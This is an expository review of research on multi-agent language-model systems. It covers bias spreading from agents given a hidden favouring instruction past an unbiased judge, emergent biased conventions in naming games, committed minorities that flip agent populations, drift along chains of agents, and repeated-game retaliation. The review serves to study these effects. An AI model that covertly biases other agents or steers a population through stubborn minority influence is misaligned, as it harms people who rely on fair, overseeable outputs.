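The second column is the most direct evidence on whether one agent's bias spreads to another. Only the summarising agent had the instruction, so any shift had to pass through its text. Gemini's predictor moved by 22.8 points and Qwen's by 14.5. The other three shifts are hard to distinguish from zero, given standard errors of about 5 to 7 points. Bias can therefore spread through ordinary-looking text in recent models, but not in all of them.

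Wu and colleagues conclude that biasing all the agents in a group has a larger effect than the sum of biasing each one alone, but this held for only two of the five models. Their best example is Gemini. In the largest system, the effects of biasing each of its three agents alone add up to 18.8 points, while biasing all three produced 36.6. GPT-5.4 also exceeded its sum, by a small margin. For Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, the combined effect was smaller than the sum.

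Gemini's large shift when both agents are biased has a simple mechanical explanation, which doesn't require either agent to persuade the other. When only the predictor is biased, it disagrees with the statistical model about some borderline students, but the unbiased judge overrules many of its decisions (a shift of 7.7 points). When only the judge is biased, few disagreements reach it (0.8 points). When both are biased, the predictor creates disagreements and the judge settles them to the favoured group's advantage, so neither safeguard limits the shift.

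Whether a system amplifies or suppresses bias also depends on what it is compared with. The largest system, with every agent biased, produced a smaller shift than one biased agent working alone in four of the five models. The unbiased statistical model accounts for some of that reduction, because its answer stands whenever the predictor agrees with it. The middle system has no such protection, yet it still shifted less than the lone predictor in Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen when both its agents were biased. This happened in all five models when the instruction favoured male students of Portuguese. Most of the individual differences are within the margin of error. They could also arise because the summarising agent's standard prompt requests advice on using the data fairly, which may have restrained the predictor even when the hidden instruction accompanied it.

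## When does chance decide which convention a population adopts?

A convention is a choice that works because other people make it too, such as driving on the left. Several options would usually serve equally well, so early accidents could decide which one a population adopts. In experiments with language model agents, chance decides the outcome in some small populations. In large ones that start with no history, the same option wins in every run that reaches agreement. The winning option can be one that a single agent shows no preference for, or even disfavours.

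### The naming game

Most of this evidence comes from the naming game, which researchers had earlier used with human players and with simple simulated agents. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had populations of language model agents play it, usually 24 at a time:

1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, a list of allowed names (usually single letters, shuffled afresh for each agent) and a record of its last five encounters. The record gives both players' choices, whether they matched and the points scored.
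3. Both agents choose a name at the same time, without talking to each other.
4. If the names match, each agent gains 100 points. If they differ, each loses 50.
5. The software updates both records, dropping the oldest encounter when there are more than five, and picks another pair.

The prompt describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and doesn't mention a population, although an agent's five remembered encounters may have been with five different agents. Agents earn nothing for group-wide agreement and can't see how common a name is. In a population round, the number of encounters equals the number of agents, so each agent plays twice on average.

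In the classical naming game, simulated agents follow a fixed rule, and each keeps a list of the names it has heard. If the hearer already knows the name a speaker uses, both delete all their other names; otherwise, the hearer adds the name to its list. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) identifies two ways language models can depart from this rule. An agent may keep rival names after hearing one it knows, or it may discard its whole list for a name it has never heard. Discarding the list may help explain why models often agree quickly. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model that reached a convention did so at least twice as fast as the classical agents, which took a median of 2,076 encounters.

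### Agreement without a leader

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B Chat, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ten letters to choose from, populations of each model settled on a single letter. This took at most about 15 population rounds, except with Llama 2. Some letters won much more often than others, but the winner varied from run to run, so the results showed both bias and path dependence.

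Using only two letters, Q and M, makes it easier to compare the group with its members. The researchers ran 40 games per model and recorded thousands of first choices by agents with empty records.

| Model | First choices for M, per cent | Runs ending on M | Runs ending on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7 | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8 | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 50.1 | 36 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2 | 26 | 14 |

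None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from half. Llama 3 agents, if anything, leaned towards Q, yet M won every time, so the group's bias can't be an amplified first-choice preference. The evidence for Claude is much weaker, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time.

The result also depends on which names the agents choose between. With Llama 3, X beat Y in 40 of 40 runs and Alice beat Bob in 40 of 40, but F beat J in only 24 of 40. Flint Ashery and colleagues count the F and J result as a collective bias too, although 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 27 per cent of the time. For F and J, then, the model shows path dependence but no detectable bias, whereas for Q and M it shows a strong bias and no visible path dependence in the same game.

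Agents can agree quickly without negotiating if they already favour the same option. For five of the models tested in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, agents matched on the first name in the list in every one of the first 20 encounters, though an agent choosing at random would pick that name only one time in ten. Flint Ashery and colleagues saw the same with Llama 3 when they let agents choose from the whole alphabet, because agents overwhelmingly chose A from the start.

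### How neutral agents produce a biased group

To find the source of the bias, Flint Ashery and colleagues followed Llama 3.1 agents through their first three encounters. After one encounter, agents nearly always repeated their chosen name if it had matched their partner's and switched to the partner's name if it had not. Across the four possible records of that encounter, they chose M 48.7 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from half.

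The imbalance appeared in the third encounter. Agents that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time, while agents that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q 45.1 per cent of the time. These rates would have been equal if the two letters were interchangeable. Averaged over the eight most likely records, the rate of choosing M was 56.3 per cent. From then on, agents met M and matched on it more often, which increased its lead.

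"Individually unbiased" therefore means only that an agent with an empty record has no preference. The lopsided response to a mixed record is also a property of a single model, and a tester could find it by showing made-up records to an isolated agent. Tests on single agents can predict the group's bias if they include the histories that interaction produces.

Critics have argued that such results can't be told apart from data leakage, in which a model repeats what it read about the game during training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) says that the aim was to study models in an established experimental setting, not to show that conventions arise under arbitrary conditions. Leakage could well explain why agents try to coordinate, but it explains the bias less convincingly, because a text about the game is unlikely to teach a model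 to prefer M to Q. Biased agreement also appeared when the names were random six-character strings and the model had no initial preference between them.

### Preferences amplified, created and reversed

The same three researchers, joined by Romualdo Pastor-Satorras, extended the work in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, which *PNAS* published in August 2026. They tested GPT-4o, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 70B and QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman". Large populations of live agents would have cost too much, so the researchers extracted each model's probability of choosing either word after each of the 1,365 possible records of up to five remembered encounters. Simulated agents then drew their choices from these probabilities.

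Using stored probabilities in place of live answers seems sound. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers checked 64 records and found a significant difference between the two in four of them, when chance alone would produce about three. Games between live agents also gave similar results in the three combinations of model and word pair they compared.

For each model and pair, they ran 1,000 games with 24 agents. Interaction affected individual preferences in three ways, each of which occurred in both GPT-4o and Llama:

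- It amplified a preference for "Mexican" over "American".
- It created a preference for "African" over "White" in agents that had none.
- It reversed a preference for "straight" over "gay", so that groups more often settled on "gay".

The classical naming game can reproduce only the first of these, and only if its agents have a built-in preference. The direction also varied by model. Phi-4 and QwQ populations favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations favoured "his", although the four models had almost the same first-choice tendencies on this pair.

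The words in these pairs are labels in a matching game and don't refer to anyone. A population that settles on "gay" has therefore made no judgment about gay people, and the results are not evidence of prejudice in the sense of the stereotype experiments. The pairs do show that a group can adopt the opposite of the preference measured in one agent.

### Chance and group size

The clearest evidence on the role of chance comes from repeating the game with populations of different sizes. The table shows how often GPT-4o populations settled on "African" rather than "White". The last column is a calculated control for pooling. It gives the highest rate a single majority vote could produce if each agent answered alone and was neutral by the paper's standard, which allows a lean of about 0.7 percentage points.

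| Agents | Runs ending on "African", per cent | Highest share from a neutral vote, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9 | 51 |
| 10 | 72.0 | 52 |
| 100 | 98.1 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 67 |

Pooling alone falls far short of these figures, so interaction must have produced most of the bias.

Chance has a large influence in a population of three, because a few early matches on "White" fill most of the agents' records and the group can reach agreement within a few population rounds. In a population of 1,000, early accidents largely cancel out, as in the threshold model of debate. But the small asymmetry in how agents respond to mixed records affects all of them in the same direction, and it has time to build up before any word takes over.

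The population size at which chance stops mattering varies widely. Llama populations choosing between "short" and "tall" gave the same result every time with just two agents, whereas QwQ populations choosing between "Black" and "White" remained unpredictable up to about 10,000 agents. A test at one size can also predict the wrong convention for another, because Llama populations reversed from "straight" to "gay" only with six or more agents.

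### The mean-field equation

*Group size effects* explains the loss of chance with an equation for an infinitely large population:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose record is k, for example five matches on "African". The first term is negative because agents replace their records whenever they play. The sum adds the agents that acquire record k. The chance of pairing an agent with record i and one with record j is xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that the first of them leaves the encounter with record k. The equation contains no random draws, so the population always follows the same course from a given starting point.

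A simpler version with real numbers shows how it works. Suppose that agents remember only their last encounter and always respond as Llama 3.1 did after its first one. Let m be the share of choices that are M. An agent's last encounter was then M against M with probability m², Q against Q with probability (1 − m)², and each of the two mixed cases with probability m(1 − m). Using the response rates that Flint Ashery and colleagues report, the next share is

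m′ = 0.990m² + 0.956m(1 − m) + 0.003(1 − m)²

where 0.956 adds the rates for the two mixed cases. Starting from 0.5, the share falls to 0.487, then 0.474, and eventually settles near 0.06. Even a population that begins with everyone on M drifts to the same place, because 1 becomes 0.990, then 0.980, and so on. Agreement on M is unstable in this version, meaning that small departures from it grow. The state near 0.06 is stable, because the population returns to it after a small disturbance.

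Real Llama 3.1 populations, which remembered five encounters, did the opposite. M won all 40 games, and when the researchers started a population fully agreed on Q, it moved to M on its own. Memory length can therefore change which convention is stable. Flint Ashery and colleagues similarly warn that predicting the winner from the second encounter would give the wrong answer.

### Large populations can still depend on their history

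When two different agreements are both stable, each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which a population ends up in that agreement. All the games in *Group size effects* start from the same point, with empty records. From there, a large population always reaches the same agreement, while chance can move a small one into the other basin.

The earlier version of the paper lists the stability of both agreements for every model and pair:

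| Model | Both agreements stable | Only one stable | Neither stable, or borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 pairs | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 11 pairs | 0 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 8 pairs | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 pairs | 6 | 3 |

(Large Llama populations never settled on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more".)

So in a large population with no history, the outcome is biased but no longer path dependent, since repeated runs all end on the same convention. History can still matter, as the first row shows. If somebody had already brought a large GPT-4o population to agree on the less favoured word, it could keep using that word. Repeated runs from empty records would not reveal this.

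*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* tested different starting points in a game where agents had no memory but saw the current opinion of every other agent. In its main example, 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, they consistently moved towards the first. When 70 per cent of the agents started with the second, some runs ended there, and when 90 per cent did, almost all runs ended there. But when the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", agents running on the same model ended on renewable energy from every starting split. Under the fitted theory, more than 60 per cent of about 100 opinion pairs have two stable states for Gemma, compared with about 30 per cent for GPT-5 Mini.

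These shares may overstate what would happen in ordinary discussions. The prompt contained a list of other agents' opinions and a request to choose one, with no arguments or other reasons to choose either. An agent with so little information can do little except copy the majority or follow its own preference.

### One model, two words and no task

The naming-game results have a similar limitation. In real systems, one option usually works better than another for the task, and that difference could outweigh the small asymmetries that decide between two letters. *Group size effects* reports that collective bias still grew with population size when agents gave short written reasons for their choices, but those agents were only trying to match each other.

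Every population also ran on a single model, so all its agents had the same asymmetries. In a mixed group of GPT-4o and Phi-4 agents, some would tend towards "his" and others towards "her". These tendencies might cancel out and leave more to chance, even in a large group, but the study didn't test this. The study also didn't restrict which agents could meet. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) examines such restrictions by running the same stored probabilities on networks.

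### Overturning a convention

A committed minority is a group of agents that always give the same answer, whatever the others say. Flint Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement on Q or M, then introduced committed agents that always chose the other letter. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that changed the convention, and the percentage of the population they made up.

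| Model | Population | Needed to overturn Q | Needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

In three of the four models, M was harder to overturn than Q, which is expected because M usually won from a fresh start. The exception was Claude, which also showed the weakest evidence of a bias towards M.

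The differences between models are harder to interpret. Llama 3 agents remembered three encounters instead of five, which may have made them quicker to forget the old convention. Their results also come from only three runs, compared with ten for the other models. The thresholds for those other models apply only to a period of 30 population rounds, and a smaller committed group might have succeeded with more time.

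In an earlier experiment with people, the share of committed members needed to change a group's convention was about 25 per cent. Language models have no single threshold. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, two models changed their convention when 20 per cent of agents were committed, five needed 30 per cent or more, and two did not change at any share tested.

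The conformity study's equations can be used to calculate the threshold if the stubborn agents are counted in the average opinion that the others respond to. With the values used earlier to illustrate the threshold model of debate, β = 1.5 and a slight individual preference of h = 0.05, the calculated tipping point is about 6 stubborn agents for every 100 ordinary ones when the group has settled on the option its members slightly disfavour. Overturning the favoured option takes about 14. In either case, the new majority survives after the stubborn agents leave because it is also a stable state.

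Experiments confirmed that agents can keep a new position after the stubborn agents that caused the switch are gone. The researchers added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary Gemma agents, which then switched from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification" and did not switch back when the 35 were gone. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. The 35 made up about 41 per cent of the population, but the study reports that fewer than 10 per cent sufficed for some pairs. Agents respond to the opinions they see, so a minority that posts more often than everyone else could have as much influence as a larger one.

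### Agents that hold an extreme opinion

A committed minority can also influence agents that have not yet agreed on anything. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) had 50 agents discuss four policies for ten rounds. Opinions ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Up to ten agents always stayed at +2, while the rest started at −1, 0 or +1 and could move by at most one step per round. Every agent read all the others' opinions and reasons. The paper lists the model as Llama 3.2-8B, but Meta's 3.2 series has no 8-billion-parameter version, so the exact model is uncertain.

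The table shows how far the ordinary agents moved on average over 15 runs. They started near 0, so the largest possible average shift was about 2.

| Fixed agents | AI safety regulation | Vaccine mandates | Stricter immigration policy | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 |
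| 10 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

On three of the topics, agents moved well towards agreement without any fixed agents, so only the increase above the first row can count as the minority's effect. That effect is clearest for AI safety regulation because the baseline shift was almost zero. On that topic, six fixed agents, or 12 per cent of the group, moved the others by more than a full step. Most of the change on every topic came in the first three rounds.

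Berjawi and colleagues conclude that language makes agents more open to minority influence than a classical numerical model predicts, but their comparison is weak evidence for this because the gap depends on a setting they chose for the model. They gave each ordinary agent's starting opinion half the weight in every update, and ten fixed agents then moved the others by only 0.47. With that weight at zero, the same equations would eventually bring every agent to +2.

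On the three topics with a baseline drift, the fixed agents always argued for the side the model already tended towards. Berjawi and colleagues suggest placing them at −2 next. If opinions behave like the letters in the naming game, moving a group against its drift should take a larger minority.

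## What survives when text passes through a chain of agents?

In the chains that chose among three people, every agent also received the original question. In other chains, each agent reads only what the previous agent wrote. Researchers who study how languages change call this iterated learning. Their theory predicts that the first text often stops affecting the output, which comes to reflect the learners' shared biases instead. Experiments with language models show similar drift, and its speed depends on the task and on how much of the original record each agent can read.

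### The convergence theorem

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analyzed chains of learners that follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. All learners start with the same prior, a probability for each possible hypothesis (here, each possible language). A learner reads its predecessor's sentences, updates these probabilities, settles on one hypothesis and produces new sentences from it.

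Suppose each learner reads the previous learner's text, updates its probabilities, and samples a hypothesis from them. Further down the chain, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner read. This happens because the first text affects later learners only through their predecessors' choices, while the prior affects every choice directly. The amount of text passed along changes how quickly the chain converges, but not the distribution it converges to.

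Both this result and the theorem Page used to question permanent lock-in require that a chain can move from any hypothesis to any other. This result also assumes that learners know how often messages are wrong.

### A chain with two options

Suppose the prior is 0.6 for option A and 0.4 for option B. Each agent chooses an option and sends a one-letter message, which is wrong 20 per cent of the time. An agent that reads "A" should assign A a probability of (0.8 × 0.6)/(0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), or 0.857, and an agent that reads "B" should assign A a probability of 0.273.

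If the agents sample, an agent whose predecessor held A will hold A with probability 0.8 × 0.857 + 0.2 × 0.273, or 0.74. If the predecessor held B, the probability is 0.39. In a chain that starts with B, the chance of A is therefore 39 per cent after one handover, then 53, 57 and 59 per cent after the next three. It settles at 60 per cent whether the chain starts with A or B.

Agents that always choose the likelier option behave differently. At 20 per cent noise, an agent should give A a probability of 0.857 after reading "A" and 0.273 after reading "B", so it chooses whichever option the message reports. Errors are equally common in both directions, so in the long run the chain is on A only half the time. At 45 per cent noise, even an agent that reads "B" should still give A a probability of 0.55, so it chooses A, as does every agent after it.

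| Decision rule | Wrong messages | Chooses A with no message | Chooses A late in the chain | Share of the start's effect left after each handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 20% | 60% | 60% | 35% |
| Sample | 45% | 60% | 60% | 1% |
| Take the likelier option | 20% | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| Take the likelier option | 45% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The decision rule and the noise thus determine whether a chain reproduces the prior, erases it or turns it into unanimity. The chain does not choose A more often than isolated agents would in any of the four cases, so it shows no amplification relative to the independent control. The last row is the usual example of amplification because a belief of 0.6 becomes a choice of A every time, but an isolated agent with the same rule does the same.

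Language models can resemble either kind of learner. At a temperature of 1 they come close to sampling, and near zero they nearly always choose the more likely option.

### Testing the theory on language models

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply the theory to models that learn from examples in their prompts. They assume that such a model updates roughly by Bayes' rule and then acts on the most likely hypothesis. From this they derive that a long enough chain will settle on one hypothesis at a peak of the prior, and they conclude that amplification of the bias is guaranteed. This is too strong as a general claim, because the agents in the third row of the table also act on the more likely option, yet they keep switching and end up favouring neither.

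Their main experiment used a puzzle in which some of five objects turn on a light. Each agent read examples of which objects were present and whether the light was on. It then stated a rule that labelled each object "on", "off" or "undetermined", and used that rule to write new examples for the next agent. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku or Mixtral 8x7B, all now old models. Over the generations, the models' probabilities concentrated on fewer and fewer of the 243 possible rules, and this happened faster at lower temperatures.

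To introduce a bias, the researchers renamed one object "screen" and added a sentence to the prompt about turning off the screen after the experiment. This made rules that labelled the screen "off" more likely in advance. They tried six prompts of different strengths. With five of them, the probability of "off" rose to nearly 1 when the examples gave weak evidence, but stronger evidence limited the bias.

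These curves show a bias growing along a chain, but not whether it became stronger than the model's prior. Ren and colleagues could not measure the prior in this task, because a model needs at least one example before it can state a rule. The bias would climb in a similar way if the chain were only returning to a strong prior, as chains of sampling learners do.

They also tested filters on what passes to the next generation. At the end of each generation, either the model itself or an external program checked the proposed rule against the eight examples that had started the chain, and the model revised the rule if it failed. The table shows the final rules with no check and with the external program.

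| Model | Opening examples explained, no check | With external check | Screen "off", no check | With external check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, older version | 4.8 of 8 | 7.7 of 8 | 70% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, newer version | 5.6 of 8 | 7.4 of 8 | 80% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.4 of 8 | 7.5 of 8 | 90% | 90% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.5 of 8 | 6.5 of 8 | 20% | 30% |

Without a check, the final rules often contradicted the examples the chain started from. The external check repaired much of this, and models that checked their own rules scored in between, at 6.6 to 7.0. But the external check caught only rules that contradicted the examples, so it did nothing against the planted bias, since a rule with the screen "off" fitted all eight. Ren and colleagues wanted that bias to win in this test. The check also returned the opening examples to the chain in every generation, so part of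 its success came from keeping the original text in the chain.

A filter that targeted the bias directly worked better. In another task, each generation of agents invented acronyms using examples from the previous one, and the acronyms drifted towards common English words. When ten of the 20 opening examples were common words, the share of common words rose to 96 per cent without a filter, but ended at 50 per cent when the researchers passed on only examples with uncommon acronyms.

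### The telephone game

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, studied ordinary prose without assuming that language models have priors. They started from 20 human-written texts, including scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. Each text passed through a chain of 50 agents. Every agent in a chain received the same instruction, which was either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. They ran each combination of text and instruction five times with each of six models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B), for a total of 1,800 chains.

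One opening text is an angry message to a former friend, with accusations of lying and a quarrel about service in Vietnam. After 50 rephrasings by GPT-3.5 agents, it was still a message ending a friendship over dishonesty and remarks about Vietnam. When 50 agents instead took inspiration from one another, it became an appeal for authentic relationships. When agents instead continued the text 50 times, it became a tribute to a beloved friend who had died.

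The researchers scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. They fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its opening score. If the line is 0.4 + 0.2 × the opening score, texts that open at −0.5 and 1 end at 0.3 and 0.6, and a text that opens at 0.5 stays there. The attractor, the point towards which texts move, is therefore 0.5. Its strength is 1 minus the slope, which is 0.8 here. A strength of 1 means the opening score has no influence on the final score, and a strength of 0 means its influence is undiminished.

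- **Toxicity** had the strongest attractor. It fell quickly to almost zero for nearly every text.
- **Positivity** largely kept its original spread when agents rephrased. It ended higher in the two freer tasks, by roughly 0.1 to 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.
- **Difficulty** could survive one rewriting and still change greatly over many.
- **Length** moved in different directions. Texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and the small Llama model, and longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral.

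Freer instructions made the attraction stronger. Its strength was 0.22 to 0.42 higher (95 per cent interval) when agents continued a text than when they rephrased it, and fell in between when they took inspiration from it. Part of this difference comes from the task design, because an agent that continues a text passes on only the continuation, so the original leaves the chain after one step. A follow-up with the small Llama model avoided this problem by using a single task and varying only how much change was allowed, from "very minor" to "radical". Attraction again grew with freedom, except for length.

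The result of a single rewriting can also fail to predict results later in the chain. When agents took inspiration from the text, Mistral's output was less toxic than the small Llama model's after one step, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic.

Higher temperatures strengthened the attraction in the two more constrained tasks. This is compatible with the result from Okawa's debates, even though a higher temperature weakened the shared lean there. In a chain, randomness damages the message, and the theory of iterated learning predicts that the starting text's influence fades sooner when messages are noisier.

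The straight-line method cannot represent more than one attractor. Any line with a slope between 0 and 1 has exactly one, so the method was always likely to find one. With both Llama models, positivity ended in two separate clusters. These could reflect two attractors, each with its own basin of attraction, in which case the opening text or an early accident might decide where a chain ends.

### When the first text still shows

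A chain's starting point may affect its output for a long time, even if that effect eventually disappears. In the two-option chain of sampling agents, if only 1 per cent of messages are wrong, the effect takes about 17 handovers to halve, which is more handovers than most real workflows have.

If no message is ever wrong, every agent holds what the first one held, so path dependence is complete. Griffiths and Kalish call such states sinks, because a chain that enters one never leaves. Near-perfect copying can also preserve the starting state if it improves fast enough. For example, if the chance of a misreading starts at 5 per cent and halves at each handover, the chance that anyone ever misreads is below 10 per cent. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang (2016) proved that ordinary chains lose what the first teacher taught, but that a slight, steady increase in the length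 of the lessons preserves it.

A chain can also enter a cycle of repeating texts. A model that always outputs its most likely wording gives the same reply whenever it receives the same text, so once a text recurs, everything after it recurs too. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that texts under repeated paraphrase or translation either keep diverging or enter such cycles. Different starting texts may lead to different cycles, in which case the starting text would permanently affect the chain's output.

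Variety can disappear even when no agent prefers one word over another. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) models a loop in which each generation keeps part of a body of text and regenerates the rest from its current word frequencies. If each generation regenerates all the text and draws each word independently of its neighbors, the loop is identical to a standard model of genetic drift. For example, a text might start with 100 words, half of them "big" and half "large", and each generation replaces them with 100 random draws at the current frequencies. The expected share of "big" never changes, as in the Pólya urn, but one of the words eventually disappears in every run. The chance that two randomly chosen words differ halves about every 69 generations. Across many runs, "big" is the surviving word about half the time, matching its starting share. Keeping more of the old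 text slows the process.

The same loop arises when developers retrain a model on its own output, which can strengthen a preference while reducing variety. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang (2025) found that GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, leaned further to the political right with each round of retraining. The lean kept growing even when countermeasures limited the general decline in its text quality, so the two problems seem to have different causes. Passing on a lot of text slows amplification but does not eliminate it, as in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), where each generation learns from 50,000 passages.

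### Facts and discoveries

Perez and colleagues measured tone and style, not truth. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) reports that agents in a chain made more false statements when the meaning of the text had drifted further between agents. This may not show that drift causes false statements, because inventing a fact also changes the meaning.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this more directly and with much newer models. The agents played 56 small text games, each with hidden rules that fit into 300 characters. In one condition, a single agent made eight attempts at a game and remembered them all. In the other, eight agents made one attempt each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. Starting positions changed between attempts, so only knowledge of the rules was useful. Scores ran from 0 to 5.

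All six models did worse in the chain than with their own memory. Over the last four attempts, GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.12 in the chain and 4.57 with its own memory, and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 3.77 and 4.41. For four of the models, the eighth agent in a chain did about as well as a single agent on its fourth attempt. The chains kept improving, however, because each agent added new evidence from its own attempt, whereas in the telephone game nothing new enters after the first text.

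Liu varied what agents could read to find where the loss arose. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's scores on the ten games where its loss was largest.

| What the next agent received | What the writer of the note had read | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The record of every attempt so far | 3.47 |
| The full record | No note | 4.29 |
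| Its own memory of every attempt | No note | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had been there throughout, so changing agents did not hurt performance. The 300-character limit caused some of the loss, but most of it came from writing each summary from the previous one. These ten games may exaggerate the effect because they were chosen for their large losses, which also favors games in which the chains had bad luck. But over all 56 games, access to the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that GPT-6.1 Sol had lost.

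Liu's explanation is that agents can see some rules only by comparing several attempts. An agent that has seen one attempt does not know which odd details will matter, so it leaves them out, and no later agent can recover them. Consistent with this, GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 0.03 points in games that a single agent solved within two attempts, but about one point in games that the single agent solved after the fourth attempt or never solved. Telling agents to revise the old note, or to list what was confirmed and what remained open, helped little.

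With GPT-6.1 Sol, a correct fact in one note was still in the next 89 per cent of the time, and a fact missing from one note appeared in the next 14 per cent of the time. If all facts are treated alike, a two-state Markov chain with these rates predicts that notes will level off at 0.14/(0.14 + 0.11), or 56 per cent, of the facts. The actual figure was about 50 per cent from the fifth note onwards. A chain whose first note contains a fact is more likely to have that fact in later notes than a chain whose first note lacks it. At these rates, that advantage shrinks by a quarter at each handover, and about 13 per cent of it is left by the eighth note.

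False statements disappeared faster. GPT-6.1 Sol's agents repeated them in the next note 60 per cent of the time and corrected them 16 per cent of the time. At a constant 60 per cent, about one in eight would last four handovers. Only 6 per cent of the statements in late notes were false, so these chains mostly lost knowledge rather than replacing it with mistakes. Planting a false rule in a first note would show directly how long an early error can mislead later agents, but Liu did not do this.

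## How do early moves, wins and losses change later play?

In a repeated game, agents start each round with a record of earlier moves and scores. If a player never forgives an early move, that move can determine all the later ones. GPT-4 played this way in 2023, and models tested since then forgive at very different rates. In contests that eliminate losers, the reasons agents give for their votes become more self-serving from round to round, though the evidence doesn't show why.

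### One defection in ten rounds

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, used these payoffs:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 8 points each | 0 for the player, 10 for the rival |
| **Player defects** | 10 for the player, 0 for the rival | 5 points each |

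In any single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile because players can punish a defection in later rounds.

Grim Trigger, the harshest form of punishment, cooperates until the rival first defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Two Grim Trigger players earn 80 points each over ten rounds. If one of them defects by mistake in the first round, the other retaliates in the second, both defect from the third round on, and each ends with 50. If each player defects by mistake in 5 per cent of rounds, the chance of at least one mistake in the first five rounds is 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

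Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a scripted opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that first defection. They varied the names and order of the options, the cover story and the length of the game, and expressed the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. In the main set of variations, the probability of joint cooperation was at most 10 per cent in all but two cases, both of which used coins.

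GPT-4's defection was harsh but profitable, since defecting nine times against a rival that keeps cooperating earns 90 points, more than full cooperation would. But it looks more like retaliation than planning. In theory, players who both know which round is the last should defect from the start, because nobody can punish a defection in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. GPT-4 defected only after it was provoked, and it didn't change its play in the last round or when the researchers varied the chance that the game would continue.

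When the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in the third round, according to a 2023 preprint by Akata, Schulz and colleagues.

In another game, GPT-4 reacted too little to the other player's earlier moves. The two players scored only if they chose the same option, and each option gave one player 10 points and the other 7. When the other player alternated between the options, GPT-4 always chose the one that favoured itself, so the players matched only half the time. GPT-4 could correctly predict the other player's next move from the fifth round onwards, but it began to alternate only when the researchers had it make that prediction before each move.

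### Forgiveness in later models

Even among older models, GPT-4 was unusually harsh. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma than people usually do.

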